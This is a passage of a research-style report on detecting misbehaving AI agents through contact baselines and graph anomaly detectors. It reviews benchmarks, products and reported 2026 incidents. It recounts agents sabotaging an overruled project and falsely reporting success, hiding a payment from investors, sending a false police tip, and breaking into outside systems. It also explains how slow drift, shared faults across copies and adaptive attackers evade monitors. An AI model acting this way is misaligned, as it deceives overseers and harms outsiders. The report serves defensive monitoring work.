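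The problem with DOMINANT, the graph autoencoder, was instead that its results varied widely between training runs. Over 20 runs that differed only in their random starting values, its AUC on software repair averaged 0.63, with a standard deviation of 0.16. A company that trained it once might get a fairly good detector or one worse than chance, and it could not tell which it had without labelled failures.

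A more direct test would be to change a link and check whether a detector flags the change. Zhao and colleagues tried this on 82 software-repair runs by redirecting one dependency, so that a step appeared to rely on an outdated version of a file. A detector compared how far back each step's dependency reached with the distances for earlier steps in the same run. At a setting that flagged 6% of unaltered runs, it also flagged 6% of altered runs, which is no better than chance. Using the distance alone caught 12%. The researchers do not treat these results as evidence, because their edit left a mark that a simple rule could find every time.

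Reading the text worked better when the task was to find the step that ruined a run. GPT-5.5 named the step that people had marked as decisive in 45% of 126 failed runs by teams of agents. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, found it in 45% to 50% of runs. The best method without a language model found it in 21%, and random guessing in 12%. However, the data did not record which steps actually depended on which, so the researchers had to assume that each step depended on every earlier one. The links therefore held no information beyond the order of the steps. The result supports using message content, but it doesn't show what accurate links could have added.

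### Wrong answers in an escape room

*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 detection methods on teams of agents that solve escape-room puzzles. An observer picks out the real clue among fakes, a clue solver works out the mathematics or coding problem in it, and an item manager uses the answer to adjust an instrument, such as a thermometer. In the hardest rooms, a planner also chooses the order of the puzzles. The correct answers are known in advance, so software can label every wrong action as an anomaly. The dataset for comparing detectors contained 17,180 actions by agents running on five models, and 19.7% were wrong. The researchers used four fifths of the actions for training and tested the detectors on the rest.

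The table shows some of the results.

| Training data | Detector | Uses a graph | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct actions only | DOMINANT | Yes | 0.70 |
| Correct actions only | One-class SVM | No | 0.60 |
| Correct actions only | TAM | Yes | 0.42 |
| Correct actions only | BlindGuard | Yes | 0.42 |
| A few labelled errors | DeepSAD | No | 0.80 |
| A few labelled errors | G-Safeguard | Yes | 0.80 |
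| All labels | XGBoost | No | 0.88 |
| All labels | Random forest | No | 0.86 |
| All labels | G-Safeguard | Yes | 0.83 |

Having labels made more difference than using a graph. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, did best when given full labels, but an operator would rarely have thousands of labelled errors. Even the detectors trained only on correct actions depended on some labelling, because someone first had to remove the fifth of the actions that were incorrect.

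An AUC of 0.42 means a detector usually gives correct actions higher anomaly scores than wrong ones. TAM relies on normal nodes resembling their neighbours, and BlindGuard relies on honest agents resembling their teammates. Both assumptions make sense when eight agents answer the same question, as in BlindGuard's original tests. In the escape room, every agent has a different job, so an agent that differs from its teammates may be doing what it should. This probably explains at least part of the poor results. A company's agents are also likely to have different jobs.

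DOMINANT's 0.70 is the best evidence here in favour of a graph, but it did less well at the top of its ranking. Ma and colleagues had each detector flag as many actions as there were errors, and about 27% of DOMINANT's flags were correct, compared with 29% for the one-class SVM and 18% for random flags. In puzzles with several errors, DOMINANT caught 53% of the first errors, more than any other method, but only 2% of the last ones. Catching the first error is useful if someone can step in before the later ones.

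Comparing XGBoost with G-Safeguard doesn't isolate the effect of links, because the two had different inputs. XGBoost received token counts, timings and an embedding of everything the agents had written so far. The graph detectors received embeddings of the agents' instructions and messages, with a link from each agent to the one that acted next. The agents take turns in a largely fixed order, so the links are much the same whether the answers are right or wrong. A fair test would give one detector the same text with and without the links, using a task in which the agents choose whom to contact.

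XGBoost may also have had an unintended advantage. Ma and colleagues split the actions at random into training and test data, so both could contain actions from the same room. Each action's embedding included the earlier text from that room. XGBoost could therefore have learned to recognise rooms in which something had already gone wrong, which would be harder if it had never seen the room.

Results also varied with the model that ran the agents. Detection was generally easiest for DeepSeek-R1 and hardest for the GPT models. The AUC of one detector, a Gemma 4 language model given six labelled examples, varied by almost 0.38 between agent models. The agent models also made different mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 picked the real clue only 46% of the time, while the other four did so at least 97% of the time. Detectors trained on many labels had steadier results, but their training data covered all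 five agent models, so the results don't show how well these detectors would work if an operator switched to a new model.

The planner's errors were the hardest to detect, with an average AUC of 0.51 across methods. Many of these rooms had a trap, an open puzzle that would later leave another one locked for good if the planner chose it. Such a choice looks normal when the planner makes it.

### Failed runs are not rogue agents

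Neither benchmark's main tests include an agent that someone has taken over or that pursues its own aims. Labels like theirs would count a run as a success if an invoice agent paid every invoice correctly but also emailed the supplier list to a stranger. They would count an honest agent that misread a thermometer as an anomaly. The results show how well links help find mistakes, but rogue behaviour may leave different traces.

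Each graph also covers only one task, so it contains no history of an agent's normal contacts, just as in the detectors' original tests. The weak results for links within a task are therefore only indirect evidence about how useful contact baselines are.

The problem with run length applies much more directly to contact baselines. A hijacked agent that copies files in addition to its normal work makes more contacts, so its graph grows. A detector could score well just by measuring how busy the agent was. The planted insiders in the ADAMS tests had extra activity of this kind. A convincing test of a contact baseline would compare it with a flexible model given only the number of contacts.

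Mateo-Torrejón and Sánchez-Macián published a third benchmark, GAMMAF, in April 2026 as a common framework for testing graph-based defences. According to Zhao and colleagues, it plants hostile agents in simulated debates, so the researchers know which agents are bad, and it measures both how often attacks succeed and how well the defences detect them. A planted attacker is a better stand-in for a compromised agent than a failed software repair is. But a debate is still a single task, and Zhao and colleagues note that GAMMAF includes none of the generic detectors from PyGOD, so it doesn't show whether a defence built for agents would beat a general-purpose one on the same debates.

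## Do deployed AI agents have a stable normal?

Some deployed agents probably do have a stable normal. An agent with one narrow job may have more regular contacts than any employee, while a general-purpose agent may contact different systems for every task. No one appears to have published a measurement of how much a deployed agent's contacts vary from week to week, so the evidence for both views is indirect.

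### Narrow jobs and open-ended ones

An invoice agent is often more regular than a person, because it doesn't take holidays or open new systems out of curiosity. Pogorelec reports on a survey in which one healthcare security leader described authorised users who log in several times in three months and then stay away for six months or a year. COMPA's results on social networks also suggest that a profile can work well for an account with steady habits, even if it fails for most others.

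In *The Insider Threat That Doesn't Sleep*, published on the security company Splunk's website, Sharad argues that security teams can monitor agents with the methods they already use for employees. He thinks the main difficulty is getting good records of what the agents do.

The opposite view is that agents may have no stable normal, because companies buy general-purpose agents to work out their own route to a goal. An agent asked why an order is late might read the order database. Asked about another late order the next day, it might instead search the carrier's website and write to the warehouse. Exabeam's *Agent Behavior Analytics*, a white paper from July 2026, warns that two runs of the same workflow may produce completely different sequences of actions. Sharad warns that judging agents by human standards may cause many false positives, while treating them as ordinary automation may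 mean missing real anomalies.

An agent can change the order of its steps without changing its contacts, though. If the invoice agent sometimes looks up the purchase order before the bank details and sometimes after, a model of step order would flag this as unusual, but a count of destinations wouldn't change. An operator can test each measure on old logs by learning a baseline from one month and counting the alarms the measure would have raised in the next.

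### What real logs show

The largest relevant set of real logs covers coding agents on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. *AgentLogs* (2026) contains 554,496 workflow runs and 28.5 million tool calls, an average of about 46 per session. File operations made up 39.9% of the calls, shell commands 37.4%, and setup and progress reports 14.2%. These percentages combine all the sessions, so they don't show whether a single agent's mix of calls stays the same between sessions.

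Shell commands are a problem for any contact baseline. A shell runs whatever command the agent types, so one call might list the files in a folder and the next might send them to a stranger. If the graph has a single node for the shell, both calls are recorded as contacts on the same edge.

*AgentSpy* (2026) describes a way to see what an agent does through shell commands. The software records the requests that the agent and every program it starts make to the operating system, then builds a graph of the commands, files and hosts involved so that researchers can compare runs. In one example, an agent working on a bibliography contacted Crossref (a register of scholarly publications), Bing and DuckDuckGo. If the agent used a fourth search service in its next run, the graph would gain a new node, while a log of tool calls might show only one more shell command. More detailed records reveal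 more misbehaviour, but they also make normal behaviour look less stable.

Normal behaviour can also depend on how far the agent has got with its task. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) divided runs into quarters and compared calls that read or search with calls that write or execute. For several of the models, most calls were for reading or searching until about halfway through, but by the last quarter 70% to 90% were often for writing or executing. A detector that uses an average over whole runs as its baseline might therefore flag the end of every run. The study also found that failed calls can lead to extra diagnosis and retries, so a fault in one tool could change an agent's contacts with other tools. However, the tasks included standard benchmarks, and a company's own agents may behave more regularly.

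Agents' ordinary work often looks alarming to existing security tools. In legitimate work, coding agents open shells, read stored credentials and download packages, much as an intruder would. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports on 16.9 million security alerts from many companies, of which about 73,000 involved AI tools or agents. Of those 73,000, 94.1% were harmless activity and 5.8% were genuine risks, such as a coding agent running with its permission checks turned off. Only 0.02%, or about 15 alerts, were real attacks.

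These figures cover alerts of every kind, so they aren't a false positive rate for contact baselines. But they show how quickly a company-wide baseline could become outdated. The number of AI-related alerts rose nearly eightfold between February and June 2026, though much of that rise may come from more employees using AI rather than from changes in agents' behavior.

### Relearning after a change of model

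An agent's habits may change overnight if the operator replaces the model behind it. In the GitHub data, the most common model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ran 25.9% of sessions and its predecessor ran 17.4%. For another 25.3%, the logs didn't record the model, so nobody could use those sessions to check whether a change in contacts coincided with a new model. Detectors may need retuning too, because their accuracy in MAADBench varied with the model that ran the agents.

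How long the false alarms last depends on how quickly the baseline is updated. Suppose the invoice agent averages 200 reads of the supplier database a day, with a standard deviation of 10, and the operator sets the alarm at three standard deviations. The agent then moves to a new model that checks every supplier twice, which raises the reads to 400 a day and sets off the alarm.

- A baseline built from the past seven days raises an alarm on the first day, with a score of 20. That day then enters the baseline and widens it so much that the second day scores only 2.4. After a week, the baseline describes only the new model.
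- A baseline built from the past 90 days raises an alarm on each of the first nine days. It then stays too wide for weeks, because it mixes the old habit with the new one. After 45 days, its average is 300 and its standard deviation about 100, so even a day with 600 reads scores just under 3.

A patient thief could exploit the seven-day baseline, even though it looks better here. Suppose the old model is still in place and a thief copies two more supplier records each day than the day before. The seven-day baseline rises with the theft, so the average score stays at about 0.7 even after 60 days, when the thief is copying 120 records a day. With the 90-day baseline, the average score would reach about 2.6 within a month, and normal variation would probably push it past 3 on some days.

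*Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026), a proposal for a common way to monitor agents, recommends using a 24-hour and a 90-day baseline together. The detector would score behaviour against both and treat a large gap between the two as a warning sign. The proposal also requires a signed record of every change to an agent's code or model, so that a sudden shift in behaviour without one looks suspicious.

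Signed records would help a security team dismiss many false alarms after planned updates. But a new model may be misaligned, and the record could then lead the team to dismiss a change it should have investigated. It would be safer to run the new model on last month's invoices in a test system and compare its contacts with the old model's before switching.

### Agents with no history

A new agent has no past contacts to compare its current ones with. Exabeam's software usually needs about 14 days of activity to establish a baseline, though some rules need seven days and others 28. Until then, the rules that depend on the baseline raise no alarms. If a company replaced each of its agents every 60 days and started a new baseline each time, about 23% of them would be in a 14-day learning period at any moment.

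Exabeam acknowledges that an agent that runs for only hours or days may never have a usable baseline, and calls this a limitation of any method that relies on past behaviour. In Pogorelec's survey, the security chief of a software company described AI activity that lasted only 30 seconds on a virtual machine. A security team might see the network traffic and still not know which agent caused it.

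General-purpose agents make this more common when they start helper agents for parts of a task. In the GitHub logs, the mixed category that includes delegation made up less than 3% of tool calls, but one call can start a helper that makes many contacts of its own.

An operator can count a helper's contacts as those of the agent that started it. Sharif's proposal would support this by having the parent agent sign a record of each helper it creates. The proposal also forbids giving a helper permissions that its parent lacks, a rule that software can check without any history.

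Comparing a helper with its peers may work better when many helpers do the same job. If a company starts 500 helpers a day to summarise documents, one day's records would provide a fairly good baseline for the next day's helpers, even though none of them lasts more than a minute. This wouldn't work for a helper created for a task that no other agent has done.

### Several agents under one name

Building a baseline also requires knowing which agent made each contact. The GitHub data identifies agents by account name, and one name, copilot-swe-agent, accounts for 98.8% of workflow runs. A baseline for that name would combine hundreds of thousands of runs in which different models worked on different programs. To get a useful baseline, a security team would have to separate the runs by project or task.

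Conversely, one agent may use several names. In Exabeam's example, an agent appears as "API_KEY_12345" to GitHub, as "svc-agent-bot" in the database's records and under an email address when it sends mail. The detector would treat these as three users. Each might keep to its usual volume while the agent copied customer records from the database and emailed them to a stranger. Exabeam says that linking several credentials to one agent is still in research and development.

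Many agents act under the identity of the person who uses them. Suppose a clerk normally opens 40 files a day, and an agent using her account opens another 400. At first, the account will probably raise alarms. Once the detector has learned the new pattern, it will be much less sensitive, and a thief with her password could open 40 files without standing out.

Giving each agent its own account would solve much of this. According to Darktrace's *AI agents securing the path from intent to action*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends distinct identities for agents, which also make it possible to monitor each agent separately. SecurityBrief US reported that Google has a product for this called Agent Identity. But separate accounts don't help if nobody records what the agents do. Exabeam can observe only part of the activity in Microsoft's Copilot, and notes that models running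 on a company's own machines often produce few logs. Employees may also start agents without telling the security team.

### A survey of security teams

In the Abnormal AI survey mentioned earlier, published in November 2026, 46% of security professionals said they could not establish safe baselines for agents' activity (Geller, 2026, *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents*). About two in five rated their organisations very favourably, which leaves only about one in seven in between. This split would make sense if some companies mainly used narrow agents and others mainly general-purpose ones, but it could also reflect differences in how well companies keep logs or how generously they rate themselves.

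Roughly half of the respondents said their organisations maintained baselines for AI agents, while 76.2% said they did so for employees' logins. Yet about 72% considered their organisations better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities than from people. Non-human identities include accounts that run scheduled backups, which are far more predictable than most AI agents, so this result doesn't show that agents are easier to monitor.

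Abnormal AI has a commercial interest in these results. A month earlier, it had added a product called AI Agent Security, according to *Abnormal AI expands security suite with five products* (Lagonsin, 2026). The answers are also opinions, and respondents may have had different ideas of what counts as a baseline, so they are better evidence of how confident security teams feel than of how regularly agents behave.

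### Declared baselines and learned ones

A declared baseline, in which the operator lists the agent's permitted contacts, avoids many of these difficulties. Software can enforce the list from the agent's first day because it requires no history, and gradual changes in the agent's behavior can't shift it. Google's Agent Gateway, for example, applies an operator's policies to connections between agents and from agents to tools.

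Abnormal AI's *When the agent does exactly what you asked* argues that written rules aren't enough, because they can prohibit only what someone thought to prohibit. The company gives the example of an agent that tries to reach a system it has never used before, which comparison with a learned baseline would detect. This is a good argument against lists of forbidden actions, but a weaker one against lists of permitted contacts. An attempt to reach any system not on the permitted list breaks a rule, even if nobody anticipated it.

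A learned baseline is more useful when the agent uses a permitted contact in an unusual way. The table gives four examples for the invoice agent, with rules that might serve the same purpose.

| What changes | Example | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | It reads 2,000 supplier records in a day instead of 200 | A limit of 300 reads a day |
| Order | It enters a payment without looking up the purchase order | No payment without a lookup |
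| Subject | It asks the clerk for a bank code | Hard to write for every subject |
| Rare use of a permission | It changes a supplier's bank details for the first time | A person approves each change |

Three of the four have a fairly simple rule, and a rule would be easier to explain to the person who checks the alarm. But someone has to think of each rule and choose its limits. Past records help with the limits, because an operator who knows that the agent averages 200 reads a day can see that a limit of 300 would rarely interrupt its work. A learned baseline can also cover hundreds of agents that nobody has had time to write detailed rules for.

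Neither kind of baseline works well for general-purpose agents. A research agent opens new websites all day, so a learned baseline can't treat new websites as suspicious, and a list of permitted contacts would have to include nearly every website. One possible compromise is a separate list for each task. An agent preparing a report on steel prices could be allowed to read any website, but not to open personnel records or write to anyone except the person who asked for the report.

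### What is on sale or proposed

Commercial products combine learned baselines with rules. Exabeam's Agent Behavior Analytics builds on the company's UEBA software for employees. For chatbots, it monitors the people who use them, including how many requests they make, how many tokens (pieces of text) the model processes, and which tools they use for the first time. If an agent has its own user account, Exabeam applies the same rules as for employees, with baselines for system access and data use.

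Agents that use several credentials are harder for Exabeam to cover. If someone takes over an agent that reviews code, Exabeam's software can currently detect unusual tool calls or a sudden rise in activity. The company is still working on detecting when the agent approves a change without first examining the code. The white paper describes three hypothetical attacks but gives no detection rates or false-alarm figures.

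Google's Agent Anomaly Detection was in private preview in September 2026, so customers had to apply to use it. Statistical models first scan every session for outliers. A language model then reads the unusual sessions and decides whether something is wrong, and a third stage examines individual tool calls and their parameters. Google doesn't document how much of an agent's history the statistical models use, so it isn't clear whether each agent has its own baseline. A separate product, Agent Threat Detection, looks for known signs of an attack, such as connections to addresses with a bad record, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*.

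Google Cloud's overview includes no false-alarm figures either. Each finding can carry a confidence score from 0 to 1, which Google Cloud defines as the likelihood that the session contains a true anomaly. Customers could check the scores by seeing whether about 80% of findings scored near 0.8 are true anomalies. A true anomaly may still be harmless. Pogorelec reports that Google is also working on a way for customers to write their own detectors and test them on past traffic. That would let a company count false alarms before switching a detector on.

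Raza Sharif of the company CyberSecAI submitted the AEBA proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The proposal is an individual submission, not a standard or a product, and the August 2026 version expires in February 2027 unless someone renews or replaces it.

A minimal AEBA baseline records how many events an agent causes per minute, the mix of event types, the number of different tools it uses, the cost of each task, its peer group, its working hours where relevant, and how concentrated its payments are. Sharif suggests measuring concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of each recipient's squared share of payments. An agent that pays two suppliers equally has an index of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. If a thief replaces one supplier and receives the same share, the index is still 0.5. The software would also have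 to store a list of past recipients to notice the new one.

Sharif illustrates the method with an invented shopping agent whose payments are usually around $40. The agent normally generates about eight events a minute, 40% of them payments. An injected prompt then makes it attempt 15 payments of $5,000 in 30 seconds to a new recipient, through a payment system it rarely uses. All of its events in that period are payments, and the detector recommends suspending it. By then, the agent would have tried to send $75,000. The proposal includes no test results or false-alarm figures. A single $40 payment to the same recipient through the agent's usual payment system would be much harder to detect.

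## Which misbehaviour would leave the graph looking normal?

A misbehaving agent can contact a new party, exchange unusual content with an existing contact, or do neither. The invoice agent could misbehave in any of these ways.

| What changes | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A new contact | It emails the supplier list to a stranger | A list of its past contacts |
| Unusual content on a usual contact | It asks the clerk for a bank code | Past messages to the clerk |
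| Neither | It tells the clerk that an overcharge is a delivery fee | The supplier's delivery terms |

Unusual volume belongs in the middle row, because an agent that reads 2,000 supplier records instead of 200 is still using a familiar contact.

In the last example, the clerk gets about ten messages a day about amounts that don't match. Suppose that in three of them the agent correctly blames a delivery fee, and it has learned in training that clerks approve such cases quickly. It starts giving this explanation when it is false. The recipient, hour, length, subject and wording are all normal. The message is wrong only because the supplier charged no such fee, and a record of past messages doesn't show what this supplier charged today. Employees who misuse their ordinary access are hard to catch for the same reason.

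### Why better training would not help

A detector scores a contact from its record, so if a true and a false explanation leave the same record, they get the same score, and any threshold flags both or neither. Over many messages, the detector flags the same share of false explanations as of true ones, so the detection rate D equals the false positive rate F. Precision then equals π, the share of cases that are bad. If one message in 1,000 is false, one alarm in 1,000 will be right, the same rate an operator would get by picking messages at random. A longer history gives the detector more information about honest messages, but the dishonest ones still leave the same records as honest ones.

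Misbehaviour will often be only partly hidden. Suppose that a share f of the bad cases leave a record that honest work never leaves, and that the rest look exactly like honest work. The detector can catch all of the first group, but it flags the others only as often as it flags harmless cases:

D ≤ f + (1 − f)F

With f at 10% and a false positive rate of 0.01%, no detector can catch more than about 10% of the bad cases. The operator can raise f by recording more, for instance by attaching the supplier's delivery terms to each message. Software could then compare the explanation with the terms, but this would check whether the agent's work is correct rather than whether it is usual.

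Repetition can also give an agent away. If it adds one false delivery fee each working day, then after 30 working days about 120 of 300 messages will include a delivery fee instead of 90, which is nearly four standard deviations too many. One false fee a week would raise the total by less than one standard deviation. Someone would also have to think of counting delivery fees.

### Simulated sabotage and fraud

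Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tested models for serious misbehaviour in simulated companies. In one simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the main research agent on a project to remove certain internal representations from a model. It objected, and the project lead overruled it. The agent then secretly arranged for the procedure to have no effect, let the training run finish, and reported that the run had succeeded with no operational errors. The sabotage was discovered when the project lead asked whether the run had used the approved inputs.

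The agent worked in its usual workspace and posted its report in the usual channel, and the report was wrong only in what it left out. If the graph had a node for every file, a detector might have flagged a new one, but an agent that runs experiments presumably creates new files all the time.

In another simulation, GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a founder who was closing his company. It sent 11 investors notices of a final payout of $180,000 before the company's lawyer had approved the figure. When an investor asked why the sum was so low, it drafted a reply that didn't mention a $35,000 payment to the founder. Any final notice would look unusual because a company closes only once, but an honest notice would have gone to the same 11 people about the same subject.

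In a different run of this scenario, the model passed facts from the founder's files to the lawyer and later warned investors not to rely on the notice, although the founder had told it to stop. A contact baseline might well give this run a higher anomaly score than the run in which the model helped hide the payment. A high score can indicate that an agent departed from its user's wishes, but it doesn't show whether the departure did harm.

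These cases show that current models can do harm through their ordinary work, but not how often real agents do so, because the cases were fictional and Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures.

### What agents contacted in the incidents of 2026

In the best-documented real incidents of 2026, by contrast, the agents contacted outsiders. Most of these incidents took place in cybersecurity tests, where the developers or testers had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards.

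The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a simulated network to break into and ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of these runs, between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code for a real open-source project on GitHub and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it, but he refused. Agents also tried to send messages and files directly to real people.

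AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools. It found the problem when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour. They found the other cases by searching the transcripts with software and reading them.

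In September 2026, Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public store for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. In July, Anthropic had described a scan of about 141,000 transcripts that found three of the incidents. The fourth happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, in transcripts the scan had missed.

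The false police tip came from a test with a much more open task. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's October report as saying that Claude Haiku 4.5 was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One page was about an unsolved murder and had a tip form. The model wrote that it might have information about the case, which ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) also reports. The model's instructions prohibited purchases and anything destructive, among other things, but not submitting forms.

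The model sent the tip on 18 July. The notification went to the police department's spam folder, and Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic disclosed it on 9 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

In the remaining case, the victim was the first to disclose the incident. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, said on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI identified its own models as the cause, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agent had moved from machine to machine inside Hugging Face's network and carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. Hugging Face later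 reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI says in its technical report that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe.

### Would a contact baseline have caught them?

The judgements in this table are inferences from what the agents contacted, not the results of tests.

| Incident | Baseline that could have existed | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests | Other runs of the same exercise | An alarm about messages to strangers |
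| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | A rule against any outside contact | An alarm at the first outside contact |
| False police tip | None based on websites | No useful alarm |
| Hugging Face intrusion, seen from OpenAI | Other runs of the same test | An alarm if outside contacts were rare in those runs |
| Hugging Face intrusion, seen from Hugging Face | The machines' usual contacts | Probably an alarm, among false ones |

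None of these agents had done months of regular work. A test agent starts afresh in each run, so an operator would have to compare it with other runs of the same test. AISI had a reasonable peer group, since 112 of its 122 runs contained no unsanctioned action. But if agents in those 112 runs downloaded tools from GitHub, a visit to GitHub would look normal. The graph would have to separate reading from posting, or give each person on GitHub a separate node.

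Detecting outside contact in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests needed no statistics, because a model with no internet access should have no outside contacts. A declared baseline would have listed only the test network. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company has since deployed that takes a similar approach. When a model unexpectedly obtains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

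The agent that wrote to the police used a new website in every task, so a baseline would have flagged every task or none. Submitting forms may have been rarer than reading pages, but many ordinary website tasks involve a form. Comparing the message with the page would have worked better, because the model claimed to have seen someone "matching the description" and Anthropic noted that the page contained no description.

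In the Mythos 5 incident, a list of network addresses would have included PyPI whatever the model wrote. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and they would have missed the incident because they treated as true the model's repeated claim that its surroundings were simulated.

These cases are weak evidence that rogue agents usually make new contacts, because misbehaviour involving new contacts is easier to notice. Outsiders can complain about an intrusion, and network monitoring can pick up strange traffic, but neither would expose a misleading report to a colleague. Anthropic's later search of about 481 million transcripts had a similar limitation. Its first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, which was sensible for finding more break-ins but would miss an agent that did harm without leaving its usual systems.

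### Agents that are misaligned from the start

If an agent has misbehaved since its first day, the misbehaviour is part of its baseline. Suppose an invoice agent has contacted the personnel system once in every 100 contacts since the company started using it, to collect staff details that nobody asked for. After 1,000 contacts, ten have been with that system. With the same smoothing as before, the next one has a probability of 11/1,050 and a surprise of 6.6 bits, below the alarm threshold of 8. More data from the misaligned agent would only reinforce a baseline in which these contacts are normal.

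Developers can't always rule out such faults before release. Anthropic says its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment as severe as in the September incidents, although it had seen milder forms of the same behaviour. In those incidents, the fault led to an obvious change in the models' contacts when they had the opportunity to act on it. A baseline can detect an agent that rarely acts on its fault, but it is much less useful if the fault affects routine work from the beginning.

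BlindGuard has the same weakness, because Miao and colleagues trained it on runs they assumed to be normal. An operator needs a standard that doesn't come from the agent. If a clerk or a different model used to process the invoices, the old records could show that the job never required the personnel system. A declared baseline would also work if someone wrote it from the job description, but one compiled from the agent's own logs would include the personnel system.

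### Copies that make the same mistake

Comparing an agent with its peers can reveal a fault that its own history doesn't show, but only if most of the peers don't share the fault. Companies often run many agents on one model, and copies of a model tend to respond alike to the same situation. In the Opus 4.7 incident, the model attacked the same real company in all four runs of the same test. When Anthropic recreated elements of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to commit a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

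Suppose ten copies of an agent face the same temptation and act independently. The chance that at least six misbehave is about 97% if each does so with a probability of 80%, and about 5% if that probability is 30%. When most copies misbehave, comparing each copy with its peers flags the honest ones instead.

AISI's tests are more encouraging. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, so most of its copies could have served as a harmless baseline. How closely copies agree probably depends on the situation, and an operator wouldn't know it beforehand.

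The AISI runs were also not fully independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub inviting other agents to collaborate and explaining how to reuse what it had left behind, which later agents found and used. Copies that read one another's messages can come to behave alike even if they would have behaved differently alone. Many agents starting to visit the same unfamiliar page within a few hours is a warning sign that a detector could catch by grouping similar changes. A detector that only compares each agent with its peers might treat the page as normal by the end of the day.

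Using several different models in the same role would reduce the problem. In Lynch and colleagues' sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened covertly in 11 of 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one, while the other ten models never did so in 200 runs combined. In a mixed group, Gemini's covert changes would probably have stood out if the graph recorded them. But all 12 models made some unauthorised change in at least two of their 20 runs, usually telling the team about it. Models from different companies can therefore share a tendency, though to different degrees. The scenario was also tuned on some of the models, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how they compare.

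### Slow change

A moving baseline can adjust to misbehaviour that grows slowly, as it did with the thief who copied two more supplier records each day. None of the incidents above was slow. Anthropic's runs each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and AISI's unsanctioned actions all fell within four days. We therefore infer this problem from how moving baselines are calculated, not from an observed case.

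Suppose a baseline covers the past W days, the agent's daily count normally has a standard deviation of σ, and the count begins to rise by d every day. Once the rise fills the whole window, the average anomaly score is about

score = [d(W + 1)/2] / √(σ² + d²(W² − 1)/12)

The score is the distance between today's count and the average of the past W days, divided by the standard deviation of those days. A steady rise increases both the distance and the standard deviation, which limits the score. With a seven-day window and a σ of 10, a rise of ten reads a day scores about 1.8. A rise of 50 a day scores about 2.0, and no steady rise can score higher than that. A sudden steep rise would still set off an alarm in its first days, before the window adapts.

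A fixed baseline could catch a gradual increase. Suppose an agent normally makes 200 reads a day, with a standard deviation of 10. If it added ten reads each day, it would reach an alert threshold of three standard deviations on the third day. But an honest agent would also reach that threshold if the company grew by 15% and sent it 230 invoices a day. Someone would then have to update the baseline, and could mistake a slow theft for growth and approve it.

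Measuring reads per invoice would separate these two cases, because only the theft raises that ratio. But it would miss misbehaviour that leaves the ratio unchanged. For example, if the invoice agent gradually gives the clerk more false explanations, its contacts per invoice may stay the same.

### Attackers who adapt

An outsider who knows how a detector works may try to evade it. Research on intrusion detection has long shown that attackers can sometimes escape an anomaly detector by making malicious activity look normal.

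BlindGuard looks for agents whose replies differ from their teammates'. Miao and colleagues tested it against attackers who tried to make compromised agents sound more like honest ones. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini and answered common-sense questions. The table compares the results with those for the ordinary prompt injection.

| Layout | AUC, ordinary attack | AUC, adapted attack | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, adapted |
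|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.80 | 0.77 | 24% | 21% |
| Tree | 0.75 | 0.76 | 24% | 28% |
| Star | 0.86 | 0.84 | 22% | 21% |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.78 | 30% | 21% |

BlindGuard's average AUC was 0.79 in both tests, which corresponds to catching a little over two of the three compromised agents, so it was no worse against these attackers than against ordinary ones. In a separate test, the attackers worked together. In the chain, star and random layouts, their attacks succeeded 17% to 19% of the time with BlindGuard and 31% to 36% without any defence.

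The result is only partly reassuring. Miao and colleagues call the adapted attack simple, and it didn't clearly hide the attackers any better than the original. An attacker who could test many versions against the detector might do better. The compromised agents also had to argue for a wrong answer while their teammates argued for the right one, so some difference in content was hard to avoid. An agent that works alone and gives a false reason for an overcharge has no teammate whose answer to the same question could be compared with its own. Because the researchers fixed who could write to whom, the test also doesn't show whether the detector would catch an attacker who keeps to an agent's usual contacts.

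### How much harm can an agent do without new contacts?

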